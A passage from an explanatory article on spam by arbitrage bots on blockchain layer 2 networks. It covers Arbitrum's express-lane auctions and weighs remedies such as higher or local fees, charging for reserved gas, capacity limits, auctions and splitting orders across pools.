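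The holder also has to buy the head start at auction. If several traders could use it equally well, they should bid up to what it's worth, and the profit would go to the organisation that governs Arbitrum. In practice, few traders compete for it. *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (Messias and Torres, 2025, since updated with data up to April 2026) reports that three bidders won 99.74% of the auctions. Auction revenue fell steadily as some winners began to resell access one transaction at a time and competition weakened.

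About 30% of express-lane transactions failed, so the head start didn't eliminate wasted attempts. Traders used the lane mainly to exploit price differences between Arbitrum and conventional exchanges. They can see prices on those exchanges directly, so this evidence has little bearing on games with a hidden prize.

### Proposed remedies

The simplest remedy is a higher fee. Another reader who replied to Wu and Öz proposed raising Base's minimum tenfold, which would increase the cost of a simple dollar transfer from about 0.04 to 0.4 cents. Wu and Öz agreed that this would remove about 95% of failed attempts, because searching many pools would no longer be profitable. They expected the other kinds of bot to keep failing, perhaps more often as former searchers joined them. Every user would also pay the higher fee, including those whose transactions are worth little. And if the game describes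 the bots correctly, a higher fee would reduce the load on the network but not the total that bots spend.

Mazorra and colleagues suggest local fees as a more precise tool. The network would charge more only for transactions that use the programs bots contact most, or add a small fee each time a transaction reads a pool's prices. Part of the money could go to the exchange. But if the charge applied to every transaction that used a popular exchange, ordinary customers would also pay more.

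Networks can also charge for the gas that a transaction reserves instead of the gas it uses. A speculative attempt typically reserves enough gas for a full arbitrage but uses only a fraction of it when there is no opportunity. *Blockspace Under Pressure* cites Monad, a newer blockchain, as one that charges this way. But honest users who reserve too much also pay for gas they don't need.

Another option is to limit capacity. When Base lowered its target for gas per block from 70 million to 50 million in June 2025, speculative attempts used 34% less gas over the next 30 days, but other transactions also used 24% less. *Blockspace Under Pressure* argues that a limit can be worthwhile even if it excludes some users, because bots take up a growing share of each addition to capacity.

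Publishing information more often leaves less value to compete for in each period. Base's sub-blocks helped bots that react to known prices, but they didn't immediately reduce the number of blind attempts. Mazorra and colleagues warn that very short periods encourage traders to spend money on speed instead, and that the network may then collect less in fees.

Auctions could replace the attempts by selling the right to trade first after a particular event. This would be easiest when the event is partly predictable, such as a scheduled price update that triggers liquidations. The money could go to the people whose activity creates the opportunity. Solmaz and colleagues doubt that auctions can easily handle ordinary arbitrage on layer 2 networks, where there is little time to hold one and speculative bots might flood it with bids.

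Some networks drop failing transactions without charging for them. Unichain, another layer 2 network, does this for transactions that end in an error, but a bot can avoid the error by checking prices and finishing normally without a trade. In the game, the number of attempts grows without bound as the cost c approaches zero, so free failures would also remove the main limit on attempts. The sequencer would still have to process every attempt, even those that never appeared in a block.

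Exchanges can also prevent price gaps from opening. If the user in the first example had bought 2.5 ether from each pool, the two prices would have stayed equal and the user would have paid $270 less, exactly the profit that the bots competed for. Some trading services already split orders this way. On days when users relied more on these services, Solmaz and colleagues found fewer successful arbitrages on Optimism and Arbitrum but more on Base, possibly because many tokens on Base trade in only one pool. Finding the best split takes computation, which costs gas if it happens on the network. Mazorra and colleagues argue that avoiding a gap is usually worth that cost when the gap is valuable enough to attract repeated attempts.
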